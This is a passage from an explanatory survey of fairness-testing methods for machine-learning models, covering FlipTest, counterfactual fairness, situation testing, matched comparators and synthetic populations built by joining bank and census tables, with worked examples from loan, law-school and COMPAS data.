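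| 1,215 hired, counterpart rejected | −0.6 × 1.2 = −0.72 | 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 | 1.52 |

The 715 women were rejected because they had less experience than their counterparts, even though their hair helped them. If experience is a fair basis for hiring, their rejection isn't evidence of discrimination. The men paired with the 1,215 women have a stronger complaint, since they had more experience but were rejected because of their hair. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that the model discriminates against some men.

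But the model also harms women with short hair. The rejected women had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman, so some of them probably lost jobs to less experienced women with longer hair. Showing this directly would require comparing women who have the same experience but different hair lengths, rather than comparing women with men.

### Agreement with a causal model, disagreement with FairTest

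Black and colleagues compared FlipTest with a causal model of law school applicants, which calculates what a Black applicant's grades and test score would have been had the applicant been white. With FlipTest's counterparts, there were 835 cases where the law school model predicted a first-year result in the bottom half for the Black applicant and in the top half for the counterpart. With the causal model's counterparts, there were 811. There were no cases in the other direction with either method.

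The similar totals are weak evidence that the methods choose similar counterparts. The law school model placed no Black applicants in the top half, so the size of the flipset depends only on how many counterparts the model places there. Any two sets of counterparts that resemble the white applicants equally well would give similar totals, even if an auditor paired them at random.

FairTest, an earlier tool, divides people into subgroups by their features and looks for subgroups in which the model's output correlates with the protected attribute. It therefore compares people with similar records, whereas FlipTest compares people with similar positions within their respective groups.

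Black and colleagues tested FairTest and FlipTest on artificial data with one column, the number of prior arrests. In one group half the people had no arrests, and in the other only a quarter had none. The model marked people with no arrests as low risk and people with two or more as high risk, and decided at random for those with one. FairTest found a correlation between group and risk overall, but a weaker one in every subgroup it examined. FlipTest found 2,572 people out of 10,000 whom the model marked as high risk but whose counterparts it marked as low risk, and none with the reverse result. These people had an average of 1.44 more arrests than their counterparts.

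Both tools' results are accurate. The model treats people with the same number of arrests alike, and it marks far more of one group as high risk. If arrests are a good measure of risk, FairTest's comparison is more appropriate. If one group has more arrests because the police stop its members more often, the same number of arrests doesn't mean the same behaviour, and comparing people by rank may be fairer. Black and colleagues also say that the choice of test may depend on the setting.

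### Realistic records don't guarantee a fair comparison

Black and colleagues argue that the model's responses are likely to be reliable because FlipTest queries it only on in-distribution records. This is a good argument about extrapolation, to the extent that the generator produces realistic records. The generator outputs decimals, so a counterpart could have 1.4 arrests unless someone rounds the values. An audit also depends on whether the two records in a pair are a suitable match, which the realism of each record doesn't guarantee.

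De Lara and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which an auditor pairs every woman with a man chosen at random. All the records are real, but the comparisons mean almost nothing. They also prove that any classifier with equal selection rates passes the test under some pairing. Suppose the hair-length model had hired exactly 3,000 women and 3,000 men. An auditor could pair hired women with hired men and rejected women with rejected men, so both people in every pair would have the same result. The test would then miss the model's preference for long hair, even though every record was realistic.

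De Lara and colleagues warn that companies could use this to make unfair models look fair, and say that auditors must be able to justify their pairings. FlipTest leaves less room for manipulation because it pairs people by minimizing a distance, but someone still has to choose the distance. Black and colleagues say it isn't easy to decide which people count as similar. They chose squared distance because it gave reliable results in their experiments, but they allow any other distance.

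Choosing a distance also means judging which differences are legitimate. If hair length counts towards the distance, a long-haired woman is more likely to get a long-haired counterpart, and the test is less likely to detect a preference for long hair. Popoola and Sheppard match loan applicants only on financial features that should determine creditworthiness, and don't claim that the matches are causal counterparts.

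There is no natural measure of distance between categories such as nurse and plumber. In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) replace each category with a set of probabilities predicted from the person's other columns, and calculate distances between these sets of probabilities. One woman in the German credit data who borrowed for equipment had a 79 per cent predicted probability of doing so. Her counterpart was a weighted mix of three men. Two of them, who together had 91 per cent of the weight, had also borrowed for equipment.

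Their method still has to match whole distributions. In the Adult census data, with marital status reduced to three categories, about 41 per cent of women are separated, while 12 per cent of men are separated and 62 per cent are married. Even if an auditor keeps marital status the same wherever possible, at most 12 of every 41 separated women can have a separated counterpart, and most of the rest will be paired with married men. If the model then gives a separated woman a lower score than her married counterpart, the cause could be her sex or her marital status. A separated man would be just as realistic a counterpart and would make the comparison clearer.

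For these reasons, a changed result does not prove discrimination, as Black and colleagues say. A difference between groups may have a legitimate justification, such as a business necessity. They recommend using FlipTest as a starting point for investigating the model more closely. They also assume that the people responsible for the model aren't trying to evade a finding of discrimination.

### Transport and causal fairness

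De Lara and colleagues later proved that an optimal pairing can give the same counterparts as a causal model. The counterparts match if the pairing uses squared straight-line distance, the causal relationships are linear, the columns are continuous and the protected attribute shares no causes with them. Everyone's record then shifts by the same amount, as the three women's records do if being male adds exactly two years of experience. The counterparts can differ when the relationships are curved, for example if being male raises one column by the square of another. The data alone can't show which causal model is correct, since several can produce the same distribution.

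Sequential transport, a 2024 method by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, adds causal assumptions to the pairing. The auditor draws a graph of which columns affect which, then moves one column at a time to the same rank in the other group, among people whose earlier columns are similar. In a simulation with two columns, one person scored 18.2 per cent. The counterpart scored 61.4 per cent if the first column affects the second, and 56.3 per cent if the second affects the first. Ordinary optimal transport gave 56.5 per cent. With a cut-off at 60 per cent, the person's result would change only under the graph in which the first column affects the second.

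Averages are much less sensitive to the choice of pairing method. When Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared three methods on the law school data, the average difference in score between Black applicants and their counterparts was between 0.372 and 0.381 for a model that used race. If the counterparts as a group have the same distribution as the white applicants, their average score equals the white applicants' average no matter how the auditor pairs them.

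Transport can also correct a model's scores. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of predicting students' grades. It shows that, under its causal assumptions, a model is counterfactually fair if students of the same underlying ability have the same distribution of predicted grades in every group.

Their method ranks each student by predicted grade among students of the same sex and ability, then replaces that grade with the average of the girls' and boys' predicted grades at that rank. Suppose that at one level of ability the middle girl has a predicted grade of 60 and the middle boy 70. If the groups are the same size, both get 65. The method needs no retraining. In theory, the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the amount of data, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times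 as many records.

Comparing only students of the same ability avoids pairing a strong student with a weak one just because the groups' records differ. The data don't include ability, so Generali Lince and colleagues assume that an analyst can calculate it from a student's record and sex. They also assume that ability is independent of sex.

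## Matched applicants and causal models as comparators

The complainant in a discrimination claim has to show that the decision-maker treated them worse than it treated, or would have treated, a similar person from another group. Lawyers call this person the comparator. The comparator can be hypothetical, so a court or regulator has to decide what "similar" means before it can compare outcomes.

*Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) gives the example of Clara, a researcher at a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. The university denies tenure to Clara and Mike, who have each published 12 papers, but grants it to Vincent, who has published 18. Clara has no case for discrimination if she is compared with Mike. But parenthood tends to reduce women's academic output more than men's, so if Clara is a mother who would otherwise have published about 18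 papers, Vincent may be the fairer comparison.

Mike is a *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator, who matches Clara in everything except sex. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments") comparator, who resembles Clara as she would have been if her sex had not affected the rest of her record. A plain flip test creates a comparator like Mike. Changing "Husband" to "Wife" along with the sex column brings the comparator slightly closer to Vincent.

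The choice of comparator matters legally because European Union law, as Alvarez and Ruggieri explain, distinguishes direct discrimination, where a decision-maker uses the protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. (The closest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.) A decision-maker cannot in principle justify direct discrimination, but can defend an indirectly discriminatory criterion that serves a legitimate aim in a proportionate way. Mike helps to test whether the university uses sex, while Vincent helps to show that counting papers disadvantages women.

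Vincent's tenure wouldn't by itself win Clara's case. A complainant needs enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination, and the burden of proof then moves to the defendant. The university could still argue that it needs productive researchers. Alvarez and Ruggieri don't consider either comparator wrong, but they say that choosing a comparator always involves a value judgement about who counts as similar.

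### Calculating what Clara would have published

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a way to calculate a comparator like Vincent. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on other features and on background factors that the data don't record. Suppose that at Clara's university

papers = 10 + 6m + u,

where m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and u covers everything else, such as effort and luck. The calculation has three steps.

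1. Infer the background factors from the person's record. Clara has 12 papers and m = 0, so u = 2.
2. Change the protected attribute, so that m = 1.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it, leaving u as it was. Clara would have published 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 papers.

For Mike, 12 = 10 + 6 + u, so u = −4, and as a woman he would have published six papers. Clara and Mike have identical records, but according to this equation Clara achieved hers against greater obstacles.

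A model f is counterfactually fair if

f(a, x) = f(a′, x′)

for every person, where x′ stands for the recalculated features. The flip test leaves x as it was. (If the record doesn't determine the background factors exactly, the definition requires the two predictions to have the same probability distribution.)

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the university is choosing between two rules, one requiring at least 15 papers and the other requiring u to be at least 0.

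| Rule | Clara's result | Sex changed, 12 papers kept | Sex changed, papers recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15 papers | refused | refused | granted |
| u at least 0 | granted | refused | granted |

The 15-paper rule passes the flip test but isn't counterfactually fair. The rule based on u is counterfactually fair, but the university needs to know a person's sex to work out u, so the rule fails the flip test. In practice, this rule would require 10 papers from women and 16 from men, and a man refused with 15 papers might bring a claim of direct discrimination.

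Kusner and colleagues applied their definition to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's average first-year grade from earlier grades and an entrance test score. They assumed that race and sex affect both the earlier grades and the test score. They built one fair model by estimating each student's underlying knowledge, and another by using what remained of each score after subtracting the part that race and sex predict, as with u. The typical error (root mean squared) was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every column and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

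Neither ordinary model was counterfactually fair for race. Both appeared fair for sex, because the estimated effect of sex on grades and test scores was very weak. But these results depend on the causal model being correct, which can't be confirmed from the data alone. Kusner and colleagues say that users should treat causal models as provisional.

### Comparing groups of neighbours

One comparison may be a fluke, so courts tend to want evidence of a pattern. Situation testing, a 2011 data-mining method named after an older legal one, therefore compares groups. For each woman, it finds the k women and the k men with records most similar to hers and compares how often the decision-maker refused each group. These men are comparators like Mike, whereas Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, look for men like Vincent.

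1. Find the k women whose records are closest to the complainant's.
2. Use a causal model to calculate the complainant's record as a man.
3. Find the k real men whose records are closest to the calculated one.
4. Subtract the share of these men who were refused from the share of the women who were.

If a bank refused 14 of 15 women and 5 of 15 men, the difference in refusal rates is 0.6. A difference above a chosen limit, here zero, counts as a potential case of discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether it is statistically significant. This version uses the calculated record only to guide the search, so every decision in the comparison concerns a real person.

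Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried this on 5,000 artificial loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Their equations reduce a woman's salary by $15,000 on average and her bank balance by $1,200, plus a further $4,500 because the balance depends on salary. The bank approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × balance > $225,000.

Being a woman therefore lowers this total by $15,000 + 5 × $5,700 = $43,500 on average. The average man's total is about $250,000, above the cut-off, and the average woman's is about $206,500, below it. The rule doesn't include sex, so a flip test would find no discrimination.

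They also applied their own admission rule, based on grades and test scores, to the law school data. It admits only 505 of the 21,790 applicants. The table gives the number of cases found using 15 neighbours in each group, with the number that are statistically significant in brackets. The last column gives the number found by comparing each person only with their own calculated counterpart.

| Data and attribute | Standard situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Own counterpart only |
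|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | 55 (44) | 288 (272) | 376 (241) |
| Law school, race | 33 (28) | 256 (244) | 231 (190) |
| Law school, sex | 77 (57) | 78 (43) | 56 (20) |

The 55 loan cases in the first column are surprising, because the bank treats men and women with identical finances identically. They probably arise because the nearest men's finances aren't quite identical to the women's. In these cases, the women's groups had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, for a weighted total of about $224,800, just below the cut-off. The men's groups averaged about $227,900, just above it. These cases are false alarms if taken as evidence that the bank treats equal finances unequally, even though 44 of them are statistically significant.

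In the other 233 cases in the second column, however, the women's groups and the men found by standard situation testing both averaged about $210,000, so the bank refused nearly all of them. The men close to the calculated records averaged about $240,300, and the bank approved nearly all of them.

An effect on someone's finances doesn't always change the decision, though. Alvarez and Ruggieri introduce the method with the example of a woman who earns $35,000 and has about $7,000 in her account. As a man, she would have earned $50,796 and had $13,852 in her account, but the bank would still have refused her.

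The test can also count a woman as a case when her own result wouldn't have changed had she been a man. Another version, which adds the complainant and her calculated counterpart to the two groups, produced 420 loan cases, including 44 women who would have got the same decision as men. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that a counterfactually fair model can still discriminate in borderline cases. But the women's groups in these 44 cases averaged about $227,300, above the cut-off, so many of the women had probably got their loans.

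The law school results depend heavily on the causal model. For race, the counterfactual version found almost eight times as many cases as the standard one. For sex, it found one more case but fewer statistically significant ones. The equations follow those of Kusner and colleagues, who found that sex had very little effect on the scores. A woman's calculated record as a man is therefore almost the same as her real one. If an auditor assumed a larger effect, the test would probably find more cases in the same admissions decisions.

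Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that this kind of test can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy" when everyone already knows the data are biased. They reply that the result is only initial evidence and that the decision-maker can still justify the criteria. Their reply is reasonable for a single case, but if a regulator ranked banks by the number of cases, the ranking would partly reflect which equations different auditors had chosen.

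When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested non-white women for race and sex separately, only eight counted as cases on both, compared with 130 when "non-white woman" was treated as a single attribute. They note that EU law recognises discrimination on several separate grounds but not on their combination, so most of these women would have to base their claims on race alone.

### When the causal graph is wrong

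Before estimating the size of any effect, an auditor has to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. With 10 features there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeats the audit with many plausible graphs.

The auditor resamples the training data, usually 100 times, and runs an algorithm that looks for graphs consistent with each sample. The auditor can rule out some arrows in advance, for example any arrow from income to race. For each remaining graph, the auditor estimates equations, calculates everyone's counterpart and runs the model on the counterparts. If the results vary widely from graph to graph, the conclusion depends on the graph.

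In a simulation with a protected attribute and two other features, one study measured how many negative predictions became positive when the attribute changed. These results are for a gradient-boosted classifier, one of the study's three models.

| What the auditor assumes | Negative predictions that become positive | 95 per cent range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.0% | 0 to 67.8% |
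| Neither feature affects the attribute | 59.5% | 50.3 to 71.2% |
| The attribute doesn't directly affect the second feature | 18.7% | 0 to 64.4% |
| The attribute doesn't directly affect the first feature | 0.3% | 0 to 4.8% |

Without any assumptions, the range of estimated unfairness is so wide that the audit is almost useless. A simple and usually safe assumption, that a person's other features don't determine their race or sex, is enough to show substantial unfairness. But ruling out a single causal arrow, from the attribute to the first feature, makes the estimated unfairness disappear, and the narrow range makes this result look reliable.

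If that arrow is real, as it appears to be in this simulation, the audit has missed the unfairness entirely. An auditor can't detect the mistake from the range because every graph in the set leaves out the arrow. Valério and colleagues also measure disagreement among the graphs on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the safe assumption with the ban on this arrow, disagreement about the whole graph rose from 0.37 to 0.54, which might have alerted an auditor. But disagreement about the attribute and the features it affects fell from 0.37 to 0.26.

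The method gave clearer results on COMPAS, the reoffending data. Valério and colleagues assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal history and don't affect one another. Among white defendants whom the three models predicted wouldn't reoffend, between 26.5 and 42.2 per cent would have got the opposite prediction had they been Black, even though none of the models used race as an input. For one model, the figure was 28.8 per cent under practically every graph. The range reflects only disagreement about the arrows in the graphs. The calculations also assume linear equations and no hidden common causes, and either assumption could be wrong in every graph.

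Alvarez and Ruggieri take a more practical view. They treat the causal model as something for the people involved to agree on, and its literal truth as secondary. This could work when a bank, a regulator and customers' representatives design an audit together. It is less likely to work in a lawsuit, where Clara would want the equation to include a large penalty for motherhood and the university would want none.

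### Using the nearest real person

An auditor can avoid needing a causal graph by comparing an applicant with a real person from the other group. Popoola and Sheppard match each loan applicant with the closest person who has the same true outcome, measuring closeness only on financial features. A feature qualifies if it reflects ability to repay, lending law permits its use, and it isn't a strong proxy for the protected attribute.

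1. Divide the training data into four sets by group and outcome, such as women who repaid and men who defaulted.
2. Rescale each financial feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each applicant, search the set with the other group and the same outcome for the person at the shortest straight-line distance.
4. Reject the match if the distance exceeds a chosen limit.
5. Otherwise, use that person's whole record as the counterpart, including the columns that played no part in the search.

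Suppose a woman who repaid her loan has a rescaled income of 0.5 and a rescaled debt ratio of −1.0. One man who repaid has values of 0.8 and −0.6, and another has 0.5 and −0.2. The first man is at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from her and the second is at 0.8, so the first is her counterpart. If the distance limit is below 0.5, she has no counterpart. The men's other columns, such as marital status, don't affect the match.

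With matching, every counterpart is a real person, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate to an invented record. Unlike optimal transport, matching doesn't have to pair whole groups, so an older applicant needn't get a much younger counterpart. But it compares people with similar finances even if sex or race has affected those finances. In legal terms, the counterpart is closer to Mike than to Vincent.

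Popoola and Sheppard used four datasets: 10,000 artificial records, the German credit table, the Adult census table and US mortgage records from 2024. They never ran the plain flip test they criticise. Their "prediction flip rate" is the share of matched pairs whose two members get different predictions. The study therefore doesn't show how often matching and flipping would disagree, or which would be right more often.

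They mainly asked whether a model gives both people in a pair the same result for the same reasons. To measure this, they divided each prediction among the features and compared the two sets of contributions. On the German data, an ordinary neural network gave about 68 per cent of applicants the same result as their counterparts but for noticeably different reasons. Training the network to give similar reasons reduced this share to 17 per cent.

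Some of this difference may come from imperfect matches. In the artificial data, the correct answer depends only on financial features that are unrelated to the protected attribute, and the ordinary network predicted it almost perfectly. Yet the network still appeared to use different reasons for 39 per cent of people. Matches had to be similar on 10 financial features at once, so even the nearest of several thousand people could be quite far away. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences within a pair can raise the score of a model that treats both groups identically.

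The choice of financial features is also debatable. For the German data they include age, which is often a protected attribute. For the Adult data they include occupation, which can be strongly associated with sex, but leave out education as a possible proxy. A woman's male counterpart may therefore have the same job and hours but many more years of schooling. If the model predicts a higher income for him, the test can't show whether the cause is his sex, his education or something else. Matching on education too would rule it out as the cause, but would also hide any unfairness that comes from unequal access to education.

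Matching on the outcome has a similar drawback. It prevents an auditor from pairing a reliable borrower with one who defaulted, but lenders observe repayment only for the people they approve, as Popoola and Sheppard point out. If the recorded outcome is instead a past lending decision, the method pairs refused applicants with each other, so it would treat a Black applicant whom a lender wrongly refused as similar to a white applicant whom it rightly refused.

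Matching also works only where the groups overlap. An applicant is hard to match when few people in the other group have similar finances, just as a flipped record is unrealistic when p(a′ | x) is close to zero. Popoola and Sheppard don't report the distance limit they used or how many applicants had no match. Suppose an auditor finds matches for 70 of 100 Black applicants, and 5 of the 70 get a worse result than their counterparts. That is about 7 per cent of the matched applicants, but the figure for all 100 could be from 5 to 35 per cent, depending on the 30 the auditor left out. Segregation or poverty may have affected those 30 the most.

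A loose limit keeps more of these applicants in the test but matches them with less suitable counterparts. An audit should therefore report results for several limits, along with the number of applicants who remain at each.

### Can an auditor change only a person's race?

Some critics reject asking what someone's record would have been had they been of another race or sex. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that the answer depends on what race is and consider three views.

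On the biological view, race is a set of inherited physical traits, so one can at least imagine changing it without changing anything else about the person. But scientists and philosophers have extensively challenged this view. Racial sceptics believe that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists believe that history, politics and power created racial categories, and that race isn't a separate trait an auditor can remove from a person's life. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may work only with the biological view, which they call scientifically outdated.

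The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a related argument in 2018. As Alvarez and Ruggieri describe it, she objects to comparing people who are supposedly identical except for race, because race affects what their other characteristics mean. For example, an employer may interpret the same two-year career gap differently for a woman and a man, assuming that she was caring for children and he was unemployed. In later work with Lily Hu, she suggested that analyzing discrimination may require a model of what makes up a social category, not only of what the category causes.

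This objection also applies to matching. An auditor who pairs two real people doesn't have to imagine changing anyone's race, but still assumes that the same income or job means the same thing for both.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, which might be possible individually even if they are not possible together. Researchers can randomly assign names to job applications, for example, to change the race that an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart aren't persuaded, because there is no agreed account of perceived race either. But researchers don't need a complete theory of race to show that employers respond to the names. It is harder for them to show with such an experiment what applicants' schooling and careers would have been had their race been different.

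Alvarez and Ruggieri answer the critics differently. They agree that changing race while keeping everything else the same is often wrong, but point out that a causal model lets the other features change too. They also say that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative way to test for discrimination. Letting the other features change addresses the complaint that comparators like Mike ignore the effects of race, but only partly addresses the complaint about meaning. The equation for Clara's papers changes how many she has, but not how a committee judges each one. An auditor could add a term for the committee's judgment, but would need evidence of its size.

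*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) abandons interventions on the protected attribute. It proposes different criteria for counterfactual discrimination and applies them to four models of the law school data, where they can lead to different conclusions than the usual definition does.

The objection is strongest against claims about the life someone would have led had their race been different. It is weak against the narrower finding that a model's output changes when the value in its race column changes, because that finding requires no theory of race.

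Kasirzadeh and Smart leave room for counterfactuals, but want auditors to state what they take race or sex to be, which features they keep fixed and why, and whether the conclusion would survive a different definition of similarity. This could make a dispute like Clara's more manageable. If tenure requires 15 papers, she and the university don't have to agree that motherhood reduced her output by exactly six papers, only on whether it reduced it by at least three, which would be enough to change her result.

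## Synthetic populations for audits without demographic data

The comparisons in the previous section require the auditor to know each person's race or sex, but lenders often don't have this information. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that US lenders are not allowed to collect race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Regulators have instead estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. One such estimate supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over its car loans.

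A bank may have a table of occupations, savings and loan outcomes but not race, while a census has occupation and race but not savings or loans. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) combines two such tables into a synthetic population, a table of artificial people with every column filled in. The auditor runs the bank's model on these people and compares the results by race. This test doesn't change anyone's race, so it needs no counterfactuals, but race and finances must be related in the synthetic population as they are among real people.

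### Joining a bank's table to a census

The auditor wants to know how often the model approves people of each race:

P(approved | race) = Σ P(approved | savings, occupation) · P(savings, occupation | race),

where the sum runs over all combinations of savings and occupation. The bank's model supplies the first factor. The second is unknown, because neither table contains both savings and race. Ramineni and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that savings and race are independent among people with the same occupation:

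P(savings, race | occupation) = P(savings | occupation) · P(race | occupation).

They can then create a person in three steps.

1. Draw an occupation, using the average of its proportions in the two tables.
2. Draw savings and a loan outcome together from the bank's records for that occupation.
3. Draw a race from the census records for that occupation.

A second version keeps the bank's rows unchanged and adds a race to each. A third, called latent naive Bayes, assigns people to hidden classes and draws every column separately within each class.

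Joining tables can produce unrealistic records. In one test on the Adult census data, age came from one table and education from the other, and the only shared column recorded whether someone was a spouse. A spouse under 25 was therefore as likely to be assigned a doctorate as a spouse of 50. The join could also have produced female husbands if Ramineni and colleagues had not merged "husband" and "wife" into one category.

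### How a join can hide a disparity

Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose savings exceed a certain amount. The auditor joins the bank's table of 200 applicants to a census by occupation.

| Applicants | Number | Approved in reality | Approved in the joined table |
|---|---|---|---|
| White office workers | 60 | 48 | 42 |
| Black office workers | 40 | 22 | 28 |
| White manual workers | 40 | 26 | 20 |
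| Black manual workers | 60 | 24 | 30 |
| All white applicants | 100 | 74 | 62 |
| All Black applicants | 100 | 46 | 58 |

The real gap is 28 percentage points, but in the joined table it is 4. Those 4 points remain because more white applicants do office work. The join removes the other 24, which come from differences in savings between white and Black applicants with the same occupation.

The loss could change the audit's verdict. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The real ratio is 0.62, but the ratio in the joined table is 0.94, so the audit would miss the disparity. The auditor couldn't find the error by checking the joined table against its two sources, because the table matches both exactly.

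Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give a formula for the error. Let G be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, Y be 1 for approval, and Z be the shared column. The error in the group's estimated approval rate is

−E[Cov(G, Y | Z)] / P(G = 1).

For white applicants, the covariance is 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.06 among office workers and 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06 among manual workers, so the error is −0.06/0.5, or −12 percentage points. The error for Black applicants is +12 percentage points.

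A join can also exaggerate a gap if the disadvantaged group does better than other people with the same value in the shared column. Chen, Kallus and colleagues found that the equivalent estimate understated the racial gaps in about 17 million real mortgage applications, with neighbourhood as the shared column. When they instead assigned applicants a race when one was sufficiently likely for their neighbourhood, they overstated the gaps.

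The error disappears if the shared columns include all the model's inputs, because people who match on those columns then get the same decision whatever their race. An auditor should therefore look for a census table that shares as many of the model's inputs as possible.

### Tests on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

To measure the error in practice, Ramineni and colleagues took three complete datasets and set aside 30 per cent of each as real test data. They split the columns of the rest into two tables with one column in common, and trained a decision tree on the table without protected attributes. They then joined the tables and ran the tree on both the joined data and the real test data. With two choices of shared column and three ways of joining, they produced six synthetic populations per dataset.

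They compared these with two baselines. The independent baseline draws each column separately, which removes every correlation between columns. CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, was trained on the complete data, so an auditor without demographic data couldn't use it.

The next table shows how closely the synthetic data resembled the real data. The joined data here come from the version that keeps the first table's rows and uses relationship, risk score and property as the shared columns. A perfect match scores 1 in the first two numeric columns and 0.5 in the classifier test.

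| Dataset and method | Single columns | Pairs of columns | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, joined | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.588 |
| Adult, CTGAN | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| Adult, independent | 0.935 | 0.895 | 0.808 |
| COMPAS, joined | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.598 |
| COMPAS, CTGAN | 0.910 | 0.839 | 0.699 |
| COMPAS, independent | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.689 |
| German, joined | 0.966 | 0.926 | 0.628 |
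| German, CTGAN | 0.946 | 0.894 | 0.697 |
| German, independent | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.696 |

The independent baseline scores 0.920 for pairs of columns on the German data, almost as high as the joined data, even though it removes every relationship between columns. As with Latent Imitator's naturalness score, an average over all pairs barely drops when the few relationships that matter to an audit are lost.

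The errors in the fairness measures are more informative. The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The table gives absolute differences from the results on real data, so a perfect substitute would score 0. For the joined data, it gives the range across the six versions.

| Dataset and attribute | Disparate impact: joined | CTGAN | Independent | Average odds: joined | CTGAN | Independent |
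|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.063–0.144 | 0.003 | 0.390 | 0.003–0.013 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Adult, sex | 0.002–0.162 | 0.048 | 0.669 | 0.010–0.069 | 0.013 | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.057 | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.065 | 0.134 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016–0.079 | 0.351 | 0.138 | 0.009–0.040 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| German, age | 0.170–0.218 | 0.199 | 0.195 | 0.106–0.150 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
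| German, sex | 0.015–0.068 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.005–0.048 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

The independent baseline gives every group nearly the same distribution of inputs, so its disparate impact ratio is always close to 1, however unequal the model's real decisions are. Its error is therefore roughly the distance between the real ratio and 1. The error of 0.669 for sex in the Adult data implies a real ratio of about 0.33, so the tree predicted a high income for women about a third as often as for men. An auditor using the independent baseline would have missed this gap, while the joined data preserved most of it.

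Ramineni and colleagues report one exception to the joined data's advantage: CTGAN got the disparate impact ratio for race in the Adult data almost exactly right. This may be partly luck, because CTGAN reproduced the joint distribution of race and income much less accurately than the joined data did.

They also say that the joined data beat the baselines on the German dataset. For sex, only one of the six versions beat both baselines, and an auditor would need the real data to know which. For age, four versions beat both on disparate impact and three did on average odds, but even the best had large errors, not much smaller than those of the independent baseline. If young applicants fared worse than older ones, the real disparate impact ratio was about 0.8, while most of the joined tables probably gave a ratio close to 1. The real ratio is also uncertain, because only about 57 of the 300 test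 records described people aged 25 or under.

The joined data did best on COMPAS, but the shared column there was one of COMPAS's own risk scores, which no census contains. In all three experiments, both tables described the same people, but a bank's customers may differ from the census population, even within the same occupation.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) drop the independence assumption in a follow-up with the same main title, and calculate the disparity for a wide range of populations consistent with the two tables. Among the 200 loan applicants, 70 office workers were approved and only 40 office workers are Black, so at least 30 of the approved office workers must be white. At most, all 60 white office workers were approved. The same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 40 approved white manual workers.

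The bank therefore approved between 30 and 100 of the 100 white applicants. Since it approved 120 people in total, it approved between 20 and 90 of the Black applicants. The gap could be anything from 80 points in favour of white applicants to 60 points in favour of Black applicants, and the two tables alone can't narrow it further.

In 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no columns, the range always contained the true disparity, but its average width was 57 percentage points. The average over all the possible populations had a mean error of −0.2 points, which supports using the method, but this figure is low partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so a single audit could easily be wrong by that much.

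An auditor can still reach a conclusion when the range of possible disparate impact ratios is wide. In one test on Adult data, Ramineni and colleagues found that every possible ratio was below 0.8, so the auditor could report a disparity without assuming independence.

Kallus and colleagues proved that two separate tables generally can't determine a disparity without very strong assumptions. When they used county and income as the shared columns for mortgage applications, they couldn't rule out a gap of zero. For a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the range of possible disparities was narrow enough to show that the model was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose. The range was narrower in this case because some genetic variants predict both race and the required dose.

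Joined data can also help researchers evaluate fairness tests. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) merged pairs of unrelated real datasets, taking the outcome from one and the protected attribute from the other, and controlled how strongly the two were linked. The merged records don't describe real people, but the researchers know how much bias they added. On eight such datasets, FlipTest's average precision ranged from 0.43 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The best version of the fAux test, which doesn't generate counterparts, ranged from 0.82 to 1.

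### Private synthetic data

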